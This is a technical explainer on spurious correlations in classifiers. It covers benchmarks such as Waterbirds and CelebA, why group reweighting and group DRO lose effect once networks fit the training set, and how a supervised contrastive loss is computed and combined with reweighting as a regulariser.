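# Supervised Contrastive Loss as a Regulariser Against Spurious Correlations

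## What are spurious correlations, and why is reweighting the groups not enough?

A spurious correlation is an association in the training data between the label and an input feature that does not determine the label. A classifier that relies on such a feature can score well on average and still fail on examples where the association does not hold. The usual remedy is to give those examples more influence in training, but this often helps less than expected in large neural networks. Some researchers therefore add a term to the training objective, such as the supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the internal representations of same-label examples together.

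### Groups and worst-group accuracy

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard example, Waterbirds, an image dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95 per cent of the landbirds in front of a forest. A network that detected only water would therefore classify 95 per cent of the training images correctly.

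The background here is a *spurious attribute*, a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A *group* is the set of all examples with the same pair $(y,a)$, where $y$ is the label and $a$ is the spurious attribute. Waterbirds has four groups of very different sizes. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

Ordinary training takes no account of this. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) means choosing the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

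$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

The 56 waterbirds on land supply 1.2 per cent of the terms in that sum. A model could misclassify every one of them and lose little more than one point of training accuracy. Hence the measure that dominates this literature, *worst-group accuracy*, which is the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

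$$\min_{g}\ \Pr\big[\hat y(x)=y \mid (x,y)\in g\big].$$

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds with ERM until it fitted the training set. Its average test accuracy was 97.3 per cent and its worst-group accuracy 60.0 per cent. With two classes to choose from, 60 per cent is not far above a coin toss. (Each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in the test set, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. The average weights the groups by their training proportions.)

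Waterbirds is artificial, but a similar correlation occurs naturally in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The label is whether the person is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. The 162,770 training images include 22,880 of blond women and 1,387 of blond men, so a network can lower its loss by using signs of gender to predict hair colour.

Colored MNIST tints the handwritten digits of MNIST so that colour correlates with the label in the training set but not in the test set. The experimenter sets the strength of the correlation, which makes the dataset convenient for controlled comparisons. Versions differ in the number of colours and the share of digits that break the correlation, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

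*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) is a benchmark of distribution shifts found in practice, and two of its datasets recur in work on spurious correlations. One of them, Camelyon17, consists of small patches from microscope slides of tissue, each labelled by whether its central region contains tumour (*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, 2021). In the splits listed in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), three hospitals supply the 302,436 training patches, and two others supply the validation and test patches. Camelyon17 thus measures average accuracy at a hospital absent from training, which is somewhat different from accuracy on a rare group.

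The CivilComments training set has 269,038 online comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic. The label correlates with mentions of certain demographic identities, and a model trained with ERM does badly on comments such as non-toxic ones that mention one of these identities. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses 16 overlapping groups for evaluation, with a toxic and a non-toxic group for each of eight identities.

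Another text dataset, MultiNLI, matters for the early experiments. The task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether a negation word such as "never" appears, because the crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often used these words in contradictions. The smallest of the six groups, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

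### Ways of reweighting the groups

*Group reweighting* is any scheme that gives rare or badly served groups more influence, through loss weights or through sampling. The oldest version weights each example by the inverse frequency of its group. With $m$ groups and $n_g$ examples in group $g$, the objective becomes

$$L_{\mathrm{inv}}(\theta)=\sum_{g=1}^{m}\frac{1}{m\,n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),$$

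so that every group contributes the same share whatever its size. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts for roughly as much as sixty landbirds on land.

Group-balanced sampling leaves the loss alone and changes how often each example turns up. It draws a group at random, each with probability $1/m$, and then an example from within that group, which gives example $i$ in group $g$ the probability

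$$P(i)=\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{n_g}$$

at every draw. In expectation the gradient is the same as under inverse-frequency weights.

Group size is only a stand-in for difficulty, however. A small group may be easy and a large one hard. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) works from the losses themselves and minimises the loss of the worst-off group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta),\qquad L_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

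Switching abruptly from one worst group to the next makes training unstable. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues therefore keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and shifts the weights gradually. After each measurement of the group losses it applies

$$q_g\ \leftarrow\ \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h}q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

and then takes a gradient step on the model in which each group's loss counts in proportion to $q_g$. The number $\eta$ is a step size. As an illustration, suppose that the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights, that their losses are the invented ones below, and that $\eta=0.5$, a deliberately large value.

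| Group | Loss | Old weight | Factor $e^{0.5L}$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.051 | 0.185 |
| Landbird on water | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.350 | 0.238 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.117 | 0.373 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.162 | 0.205 |

If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise the weight of waterbirds on land to 0.51. In practice, training lowers the loss on the group that receives the weight, and another group may then have the highest loss.

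For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that some choice of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, they gave a counterexample in which no fixed weights lead to the group DRO solution.

All of these methods require the group label of every training example. CVaR-DRO avoids this requirement by minimising the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples that currently have the highest loss. Just Train Twice (Liu et al.) trains an ERM model for a limited number of epochs, then trains a second model on data in which every example the first model misclassified appears several times.

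### When the network fits every group

Reweighting the groups has little effect when the network is large enough to fit the whole training set, as most modern networks are. If the four losses in the table were a thousand times smaller, the same update would move the weight of waterbirds on land only from 0.25 to 0.2501. Even a large weight would multiply a gradient that is almost zero. A model with near-zero loss on every training example has already solved both the ERM and group DRO problems, so neither objective favours a better model over a worse one once both fit the training set.

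Sagawa and colleagues tested how much this matters by fine-tuning ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI, under three regimes. In the standard regime, they used the default weight decay (an $\ell_2$ penalty on the parameters) of 0.0001 and trained to convergence, for 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. In the second, they raised the penalty to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. In the third, they kept the standard penalty but stopped early, after one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI. Test accuracies in per cent were as follows.

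| Regime | Dataset | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Strong weight decay | CelebA | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
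| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

On CelebA under the standard regime, test accuracy on the worst group was 41.1 per cent with or without group DRO, even though accuracy on the worst *training* group was at least 99.9 per cent in both cases. The models had learned to classify the blond men in the training set but did not generalise to other blond men. On Waterbirds, group DRO did gain 17 points without extra regularisation, so the failure is less uniform than the general argument would suggest.

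Under ERM, strong regularisation alone reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 to 21.3 per cent. A model that can no longer fit every example must get some wrong, and the average loss is lowest when those examples come from the smallest groups. With the same penalty, group DRO kept worst-group training accuracy at 97.5 per cent, and most of that accuracy carried over to the test set because the penalty had also narrowed the gap between training and test. This result required both regularisation and reweighting.

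A gap between training and test accuracy still remained, and it was largest for the groups with the least data. On Waterbirds, it was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent but lowered average accuracy by about three points. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7 to 87.8 per cent.

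In a further comparison, penalty strength and stopping time were tuned for every method. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was then 63.7 per cent for ERM, 88.0 for group-balanced sampling and 91.4 for group DRO. On CelebA the figures were 47.8, 83.3 and 88.9. With suitable regularisation, even simple balancing therefore recovers most of group DRO's gain over ERM on images. On MultiNLI, however, balanced sampling reached 64.8 per cent, below the 66.4 of ERM, while group DRO reached 77.7.

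Such a search requires group labels for the validation set, because the settings have to be selected by worst-group accuracy there. Liu and colleagues compared this with selecting by average accuracy. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice reached 86.7 per cent worst-group accuracy when they tuned it for the worst group and 62.5 per cent when they tuned it for the average. For CVaR-DRO, the figures were 75.9 and 62.0 per cent. Tuning for the average typically led to weaker weight decay and longer training, the conditions under which reweighting loses its effect.

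### Why the weights drop out

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already found that the effect of fixed weights fades during training. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs and weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights clearly moved the decision boundary. After 1,000 epochs, the fraction of test images that the network labelled "dog" was no longer clearly related to the weights. On average, 82 per cent of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, against 78 per cent of models that differed only in their random initialisation. The comparison slightly favours the first figure, which is based on majority votes over nine runs. The experiment weighted classes rather than groups, but the mechanism does not depend on that difference.

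The mechanism is easiest to see with the logistic loss. Let $m=y\,\theta\cdot x$ be the margin by which a linear model classifies an example correctly. For a large margin, the loss of an example with weight $w$ is close to

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

A weight of 60 therefore acts like subtracting $\log 60\approx 4.1$ from the margin. If some linear model separates the classes perfectly, no finite $\theta$ minimises the loss, because scaling up a separating $\theta$ always lowers it. As training continues, the parameters and margins grow without limit, so the fixed 4.1 eventually becomes negligible. The direction of $\theta$ approaches that of the *max-margin classifier*, which keeps the nearest training points as far from the boundary as possible. This classifier depends only on where the points lie, not on their weights.

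This also explains which remedies work. Weight decay stops the parameters from growing indefinitely, so the importance weights continue to matter, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of their effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not penalise large parameters, and it restored none of the effect. Batch normalisation helped, but they could not determine why. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained these observations formally.

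Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to weights that change during training, and so to group DRO. Their class of algorithms includes everything that assigns each example a weight $q_i^{(t)}$ at step $t$ and follows the gradient of the weighted loss. For a linear model $f$ with squared loss, one step with learning rate $\eta$ is

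$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^{(t)}\,x_i\,\big(f^{(t)}(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

Whatever the weights are, each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ to the parameters, so the total change lies in the space these inputs span. If there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits every label. Any weighting that drives the training error to zero must reach that point, as ERM does, so the weights can affect the path and speed of training but not the final parameters. In an example by Zhai and colleagues with six MNIST images, five zeros and a one, ERM, inverse-frequency weights and group DRO all converged to the same 784 parameters.

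The conditions are fairly demanding:

- The model is linear, or it is a fully connected network so wide that it behaves like a linear model around its starting point. The inputs, or for a network the gradients of its output at that point, are linearly independent.
- The learning rate is small, and training continues for as long as it takes, without early stopping.
- The weights settle down to limits, and no example's weight goes to zero.
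- For classification with the logistic loss, a linear model converges in direction to the max-margin classifier. The result for wide networks needs a weak $\ell_2$ penalty as well, since the parameters would otherwise grow without bound and the linear approximation would fail.

They also asked how strong such a penalty must be before the group weights matter. For the squared loss, if the penalised model still reaches a training loss below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. A penalty that still allows a near-perfect training fit therefore barely changes the model's predictions. This agrees with the experiments on CelebA, where group DRO began to help only once the penalty was strong enough to prevent a perfect fit.

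The theorem may not fully apply to a real ResNet, because real networks are not infinitely wide and their internal features change during training. Group DRO beat ERM by 17 points on Waterbirds even though both models fit the training set perfectly, which could not happen under the theorem's assumptions. Practitioners also usually stop training before reaching the limit. Byrd and Lipton needed over 100 epochs before the effect of extreme weights on BERT settled down, whereas people normally fine-tune it for three or four. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) points out that after finitely many steps the weights can still matter through their effect on the margin. However, Zhai and colleagues cite comparisons on real-world data, including one by Koh and colleagues, in which reweighting did not significantly improve on ERM even with early stopping. The theorem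 is best read as describing what reweighting tends towards if nothing else intervenes.

### Why the fitted solution neglects small groups

The argument so far shows that the weights do not affect the final model, but that model could still classify waterbirds on land correctly. A network could in principle fit the training set by recognising birds and memorising the few pictures in which the bird is hard to see.

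Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, examined why reweighting the groups tends not to be enough. They weighted each group by its inverse frequency throughout and varied the size of the model. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4 per cent in training and 25.6 per cent at test. Wider networks reached zero training error, but their worst-group test error rose above 60 per cent, even though their average test error improved. On Waterbirds, they fitted a logistic regression to random features of a frozen network. The worst-group test error was 26.6 per cent with 90 features, and at least 42.4 per cent in models large enough to fit all the training data.

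Their explanation is that training favours the solution that needs the least memorisation. The same study included a simulation with 3,000 training points, 90 per cent of them from the majority groups, where the spurious attribute matches the label. The genuine signal was spread over 100 very noisy coordinates, while the spurious signal had almost no noise. A rough calculation with these settings shows that even the best use of the genuine signal misclassifies about 16 per cent of the points, so a model relying on it would have to memorise about 480 of them. A model relying on the spurious signal has to memorise only the 300 minority points. With groups of equal size, it would have to memorise 1,500, so relying on the genuine signal would require less memorisation. In the simulations, increasing model size no longer hurt performance on the worst group once the groups were balanced.

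They proved this intuition for a linear model with many additional noise features, which the model can use to memorise individual examples. Among the models that fit all the data, training selects the one whose parameters have the smallest norm, and every memorised example increases that norm. The squared norm grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the spurious feature, but with the total number of examples if it uses the genuine one. When the minority is small enough and the spurious feature clean enough, a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing, while a model without the noise features stays below one quarter. These conditions are extreme, with no more than about one minority example in 2,000, so the theorem establishes that the effect can occur but gives little indication of how large it is in practice.

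One remedy that follows from this argument is to discard majority examples until every group is as small as the smallest. On CelebA this leaves 3.4 per cent of the data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent and an average error of 11.1 per cent, whereas the best reweighted model, a small one trained on all the data, had errors of 25.6 and 11.3 per cent. Discarding an example differs from giving it a low weight because the network no longer has to fit it. Discarding also violates the condition of Zhai and colleagues that no weight may go to zero. However, the discarded images could still have helped the network learn about faces, which is one motive for methods that learn from all the data and then retrain only the last layer on a balanced subset.

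### The same issue in a language model

Most of this evidence comes from image networks that are small by present standards, but the dependence on regularisation remains. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to annotate messages between patients and their clinicians with nine communication codes, such as giving information or sharing a decision. They used the codes as groups and compared ordinary fine-tuning with standard group DRO and with their own variant, STaR-DRO, which smooths each group's loss over time, raises the weight only of groups that remain hard, and caps that weight.

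Standard group DRO slightly helped the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. On the three smaller models, which have between 1 and 8 billion, it lowered the codes' F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) by 1.9 points on average. For STaR-DRO on the 3-billion-parameter model, raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 with everything else fixed lowered the validation loss on all nine groups. The drops were between 0.016 and 0.068, with the largest on one of the harder groups. The range of losses across groups narrowed by roughly a third, from about 0.22–0.34 to about 0.21–0.29.

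Fodeh and colleagues interpret this in the same way as the earlier work, arguing that without enough regularisation, the extra weight on hard groups leads the model to memorise them. That may well be correct, but the experiment does not isolate this effect. The groups are label categories and involve no spurious attribute, the measure is validation loss rather than worst-group accuracy, and there is no matching weight-decay comparison for ordinary fine-tuning, which might have benefited just as much. The result does show that a modern reweighting method, designed to be more stable than group DRO, still benefits substantially from regularisation.

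### What a regulariser has to do

A regulariser used alongside group reweighting must still affect training once the classification loss is close to zero, because that is where the group weights lose their influence. Weight decay and early stopping do this by preventing the network from fitting the training set, but they are crude. The right strength varied by a factor of ten between two image datasets, finding it takes validation data with group labels, and for BERT on MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues found no $\ell_2$ penalty that improved performance on the worst group. Byrd and Lipton raised the more basic objection that if a practitioner wants one group to count sixty times as much, it is odd for the amount of weight decay to determine whether it does.

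A network that detects water and has memorised 56 exceptions classifies the training set perfectly, and so does a network that recognises birds. The classification loss does not distinguish between these two solutions, so it cannot favour the second. A useful regulariser would favour it by penalising a network for classifying a waterbird on land correctly from details peculiar to that one photograph.

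Such a penalty does not replace reweighting, as the drop to 21.3 per cent under ERM with strong weight decay shows, and it cannot supply information that the data lack. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that group DRO treats each group's training examples as representative of the group, which is doubtful when there are very few of them. Fifty-six photographs, for example, may not cover the ways a waterbird can appear on land.

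Within those limits, a natural candidate is a penalty on the *embedding*, the vector that the network computes for an input before its final classification layer. Such a penalty can penalise the network for giving a waterbird on land an embedding unlike those of other waterbirds, even when the final layer already assigns the correct label, and it need not hold down training accuracy to do this. Zhai and colleagues' theorem does not cover a loss that compares embeddings with one another, because such a loss is not a weighted sum of the individual examples' classification losses. The theorem therefore leaves open whether adding one helps.

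## How is the supervised contrastive loss computed and combined with group reweighting?

The supervised contrastive loss (SupCon) measures how close two embeddings are by the angle between them and uses class labels to determine which ones should be close. When SupCon is added to a classification loss, group weights can apply to either loss or to the sampling of examples for both.

### The loss for one anchor

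*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla et al., 2020) adapted the loss from self-supervised learning, which works without labels. Self-supervised training makes two randomly altered versions of each photograph, for instance by cropping, and trains the network to give them more similar vectors than it gives to different photographs. The supervised loss uses labels to train the network to give similar vectors to different photographs of the same class as well.

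The loss takes each example in a batch in turn as the *anchor* and compares it with all the others. Examples with the anchor's label are its *positives*, and examples with a different label are its *negatives*. For anchor $i$, let $P(i)$ be the set of positives, $N(i)$ the set of negatives, $A(i)$ the two sets together, and $s_{ia}$ the similarity between the vectors of $i$ and $a$. The loss for this anchor is

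$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ip}/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(s_{ia}/\tau)},$$

and the loss for the batch is the sum or average over all anchors. The *temperature* $\tau$ is a positive number that divides every similarity.

The exponentials make every similarity greater than zero, and each fraction is one positive's share of their total. The loss falls as the positives' combined share grows and the negatives' share shrinks. Because all the shares add up to one, the positives can have at best $1/|P(i)|$ each, so the loss cannot fall below $\log|P(i)|$, which is 0.69 for two positives. A SupCon loss that levels off well above zero therefore doesn't mean that training has failed.

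The contrastive loss formula does not include the spurious attribute. If the anchor is a waterbird on water, a waterbird on land is a positive like any other, and the background affects the loss only by changing the similarities.

Khosla and colleagues found that the order of averaging and taking the logarithm affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the version above reached 78.7 per cent, while averaging the shares before taking the logarithm reached 67.4 per cent.

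Another common version keeps only one positive at a time in the denominator:

$$L_i^{\mathrm{one}}=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ip}/\tau)}{\exp(s_{ip}/\tau)+\sum_{n\in N(i)}\exp(s_{in}/\tau)}.$$

*SINCERE* (Feeney and Hughes, 2023) argues for this form, and *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues, 2022) uses it with an added margin. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts* (Kutsuna, 2023) also starts from this form and combines it with group DRO. Kutsuna calls it SupCon too, so readers can't tell from the name alone which loss a paper uses.

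### What cosine similarity contributes

The usual choice for $s$ is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In practice the network scales each vector to length 1, so the dot product of two vectors equals their cosine similarity.

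If the embeddings were not scaled to unit length, their dot product would be the cosine of the angle between them multiplied by both lengths (*When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, 2026), and a network could raise the score of a well-aligned pair by making the vectors longer. With the scaling, the score depends only on the cosine, which cannot exceed 1 however long training continues. By contrast, a model can keep lowering the logistic loss by scaling up its parameters until a fixed group weight has a negligible effect.

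For unit vectors, cosine similarity also has a direct reading as distance:

$$\|u-v\|^2=\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2-2\,u\cdot v=2-2\cos(u,v).$$

For normalised vectors, a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.2, and a cosine of 0.2 to a squared distance of 1.6. Raising the similarity of two positives is therefore the same as bringing their vectors closer together.

*On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) gives the gradient of the cosine. With respect to $u$, and with hats for vectors scaled to length 1, it is

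$$\nabla_u\cos(u,v)=\frac{1}{\|u\|}\big(\hat v-\cos(u,v)\,\hat u\big).$$

This vector is perpendicular to $u$, so a small step turns $u without changing its length. *PACE* (2026) derives the same property for a contrastive loss as a whole. For one pair, the gradient has length $\sin\varphi/\|u\|$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the vectors, so $u$ moves little when the pair is nearly aligned or $u$ is already long.

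*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022), a method for reducing reliance on spurious correlations, computes the contrastive loss on normalised embeddings but passes the unnormalised ones to the classifier. Two embeddings with a cosine of 1 can still differ in length, so a network could in principle encode the background in their length without being penalised by the contrastive loss.

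### A worked example at two temperatures

Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the temperature determines how much their exponentials can differ. The largest possible exponential is $e^2\approx7.4$ times the smallest at $\tau=1$, but $e^{20}$ (nearly 500 million) times the smallest at $\tau=0.1$. At a low temperature, the examples most similar to the anchor can therefore make up almost all of the total.

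For example, an anchor image of a waterbird on water might be compared with four other images. The two positives are another waterbird on water, whose cosine similarity to the anchor is 0.9, and a waterbird on land, at 0.2. The two negatives are a landbird on water, at 0.6, and a landbird on land, at −0.1. The landbird on water is closer to the anchor than the waterbird on land is, so the network in this example relies too much on the background.

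At $\tau=1$, the four exponentials are 2.460, 1.221, 1.822 and 0.905, which add up to 6.408. The two positives have shares of 0.384 and 0.191, so the loss is

$$-\tfrac12(\log 0.384+\log 0.191)\approx1.31.$$

At $\tau=0.1$, the exponentials are about 8,103, 7.4, 403 and 0.4. The positives' shares are now 0.952 and 0.0009, and the loss is about 3.55.

To see which way each similarity will move, rewrite the loss as

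$$L_i=\log\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(s_{ia}/\tau)-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\frac{s_{ip}}{\tau}.$$

If $\sigma_{ia}$ is the share of example $a$, then differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_{ip}}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sigma_{ip}-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\Big),\qquad \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_{in}}=\frac{\sigma_{in}}{\tau}$$

for a positive $p$ and a negative $n$. Gradient descent raises a similarity whose derivative is negative and lowers one whose derivative is positive. The table gives the derivatives multiplied by $\tau$, which makes the two temperatures comparable.

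| Compared image | Cosine | Khosla form, $\tau=1$ | Khosla form, $\tau=0.1$ | One-positive form, $\tau=1$ | One-positive form, $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water (positive) | 0.9 | −0.116 | +0.452 | −0.263 | −0.024 |
| Waterbird on land (positive) | 0.2 | −0.309 | −0.499 | −0.345 | −0.491 |
| Landbird on water (negative) | 0.6 | +0.284 | +0.047 | +0.406 | +0.514 |
| Landbird on land (negative) | −0.1 | +0.141 | +0.000 | +0.202 | +0.000 |
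| Loss | | 1.31 | 3.55 | 0.96 | 2.03 |

At $\tau=1$, both forms pull both positives towards the anchor, and pull the waterbird on land more strongly. At $\tau=0.1$, the Khosla form pushes the waterbird on water away. Its share is 0.952, above the 0.5 where its derivative is zero, so reducing its similarity to the anchor lowers the loss. The effect on the embeddings is smaller than it appears from the table, because the gradient is also multiplied by the sine of the angle between the embeddings, which is 0.44 for this pair and 0.98 for the waterbird on land.

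Feeney and Hughes call this effect intra-class repulsion and regard it as a defect. In the units of the table, the coefficient on a positive can range from $-1/|P(i)|$ to $1-1/|P(i)|$, so the possible repulsion grows with the number of positives while the possible attraction shrinks. In the one-positive form, the coefficient is never above zero. Feeney and Hughes trained networks with both losses on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They then measured each test image's similarity to the nearest training image of its own class and to the nearest of another class. The gap between the two medians was 0.270 with SupCon and 0.854 with the one-positive form, but the two losses did not differ significantly in ordinary classification accuracy.

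For spurious correlations, it is less clear that the repulsion is a defect. Barbano and colleagues describe the extra terms in the Khosla denominator as a hidden condition that no positive be more similar to the anchor than any other. In the example, this condition acts against grouping the waterbirds by background, which is close to what one would want. (Barbano and colleagues remove it, but then add a separate term that makes the distances to positives with and without the anchor's spurious attribute similar.)

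The drawback appears in the table's third row. At $\tau=0.1$, the Khosla form pushes the landbird on water away with a coefficient of only 0.047, compared with 0.514 in the one-positive form, because the easy positive takes up nearly the whole total. Feeney and Hughes did not measure worst-group accuracy, so their results do not settle which effect matters more. A third option, from *Multi-Label Contrastive Learning* (Audibert, Gauffre and Amini, 2024), which studies images with several labels each, is to cancel the repulsion with an extra term. The term is inactive at the minimum of the loss, so it changes how training reaches the minimum but not where the minimum is.

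No single temperature suits every use. Khosla and colleagues used 0.1 and found that lower values generally helped on ImageNet until numerical instability set in. *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck* (2026) instead reports steady gains from higher values. It tested six temperatures for a student network on CIFAR-100. The accuracy of a simple classifier using the network's representation rose from 24.0 per cent at $\tau=0.05$ to 33.9 per cent at $\tau=1$. The effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions the embeddings use, rose from 16 to 32. The paper attributes these gains to higher temperatures avoiding the compression of the 100 classes into too few dimensions.

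According to *Multi-level Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025), the loss at a low temperature concentrates on the most similar negatives and the least similar positive, which is consistent with the worked example. With a spurious correlation, these will often be the landbird on water and the waterbird on land, so a low temperature seems preferable. But the least similar positive may also be a mislabelled or unusual photograph, and the loss cannot distinguish these cases.

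### The joint objective

Khosla and colleagues trained the network with SupCon alone, froze it, and then trained a linear classifier on its embeddings, so they did not use SupCon as a regulariser. They note an earlier regulariser by Kamnitsas and colleagues that was designed for partly labelled data and is trained together with the classifier. When every label is known, it reduces to almost the same loss as SupCon.

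The combination with group reweighting follows that second pattern. If $L_g$ is the average classification loss in group $g$, $q_g$ the group's weight and $\lambda$ a coefficient to tune, the joint objective is

$$L(\theta)=\sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{SupCon}}(\theta).$$

The weights may stay fixed, as with inverse-frequency weighting, or follow the group DRO update. In the CelebA experiments, Kutsuna used group DRO for the classification loss and set $\lambda=1$ and $\tau=1$ by default. Zhang and colleagues instead write the sum as $\lambda L_{\mathrm{SupCon}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\mathrm{cross}}$, where $L_{\mathrm{cross}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Setting $\lambda=0.75$ in their sum corresponds to a coefficient of 3 in the formula above, apart from the overall scale.

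The strength of the regulariser at a given coefficient also depends on the temperature. The derivatives above contain a factor $1/\tau$, so lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.1 can make the contrastive gradient up to ten times as large. Khosla and colleagues multiply their loss by $\tau$ to offset this. Without that correction, an experiment that changes only the temperature also changes how strongly the model is regularised.

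Once the network fits the training labels, the classification loss that the weights $q_g$ multiply is close to zero, so the weights have almost no effect. The contrastive term still supplies a gradient if embeddings with the same label remain apart, so it matters most relative to the classification loss when that loss is small.

### One training step

In Kutsuna's set-up for CelebA, a ResNet-18 *backbone* computes the embedding, which goes to both a linear classification layer and a *projection head*, a three-layer network whose output is used in the contrastive loss. A training step runs roughly as follows.

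1. The sampler draws a batch in which the four groups are about equally common, and random crops and flips alter the images.
2. The backbone computes an embedding for each image.
3. The classification layer predicts the labels. Group DRO averages the losses within each group, raises the weights of the groups with the highest losses, and forms the weighted sum.
4. The projection head maps each embedding to a second vector. The contrastive loss compares the direction of this vector with those of stored vectors, treating the ones with the same label as positives and the rest as negatives.
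5. The optimiser adds the two losses and updates the network. The classification layer receives a gradient only from the classification loss and the projection head only from the contrastive loss, while the backbone receives both.
6. The vectors of the current batch join the store, and the oldest ones leave it.

After training, only the backbone and the classification layer make predictions.

Zhang and colleagues apply the contrastive loss directly to the embedding, without a projection head, because they want to remove spurious information from the embedding. A projection head can discard the background from its own output while leaving it in the embedding, where the classifier could still use it. In self-supervised learning the head is useful, because a loss that matches altered copies of an image may otherwise remove information such as colour or orientation from the embedding.

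The store of vectors gives each anchor many examples for comparison without the memory that a large batch needs. Khosla and colleagues used batches of up to 6,144 images. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) introduced a method that uses less memory, a queue that keeps vectors from earlier batches. With a queue of 8,192 vectors and a batch size of 256, Khosla and colleagues reached 79.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, slightly more than the 78.7 per cent they had obtained with the large batches.

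Stored vectors go out of date as the network changes. To limit this, *Momentum Contrast* computes them with a second copy of the network, whose parameters $\theta'$ follow the trained parameters slowly:

$$\theta'\leftarrow m\,\theta'+(1-m)\,\theta.$$

With the default $m=0.999$, the copy moves only a thousandth of the way toward the trained encoder at each step, so the vectors in the queue remain comparable with one another. No gradient flows into the copy or the queue, so the loss moves only the anchor and not the stored positives.

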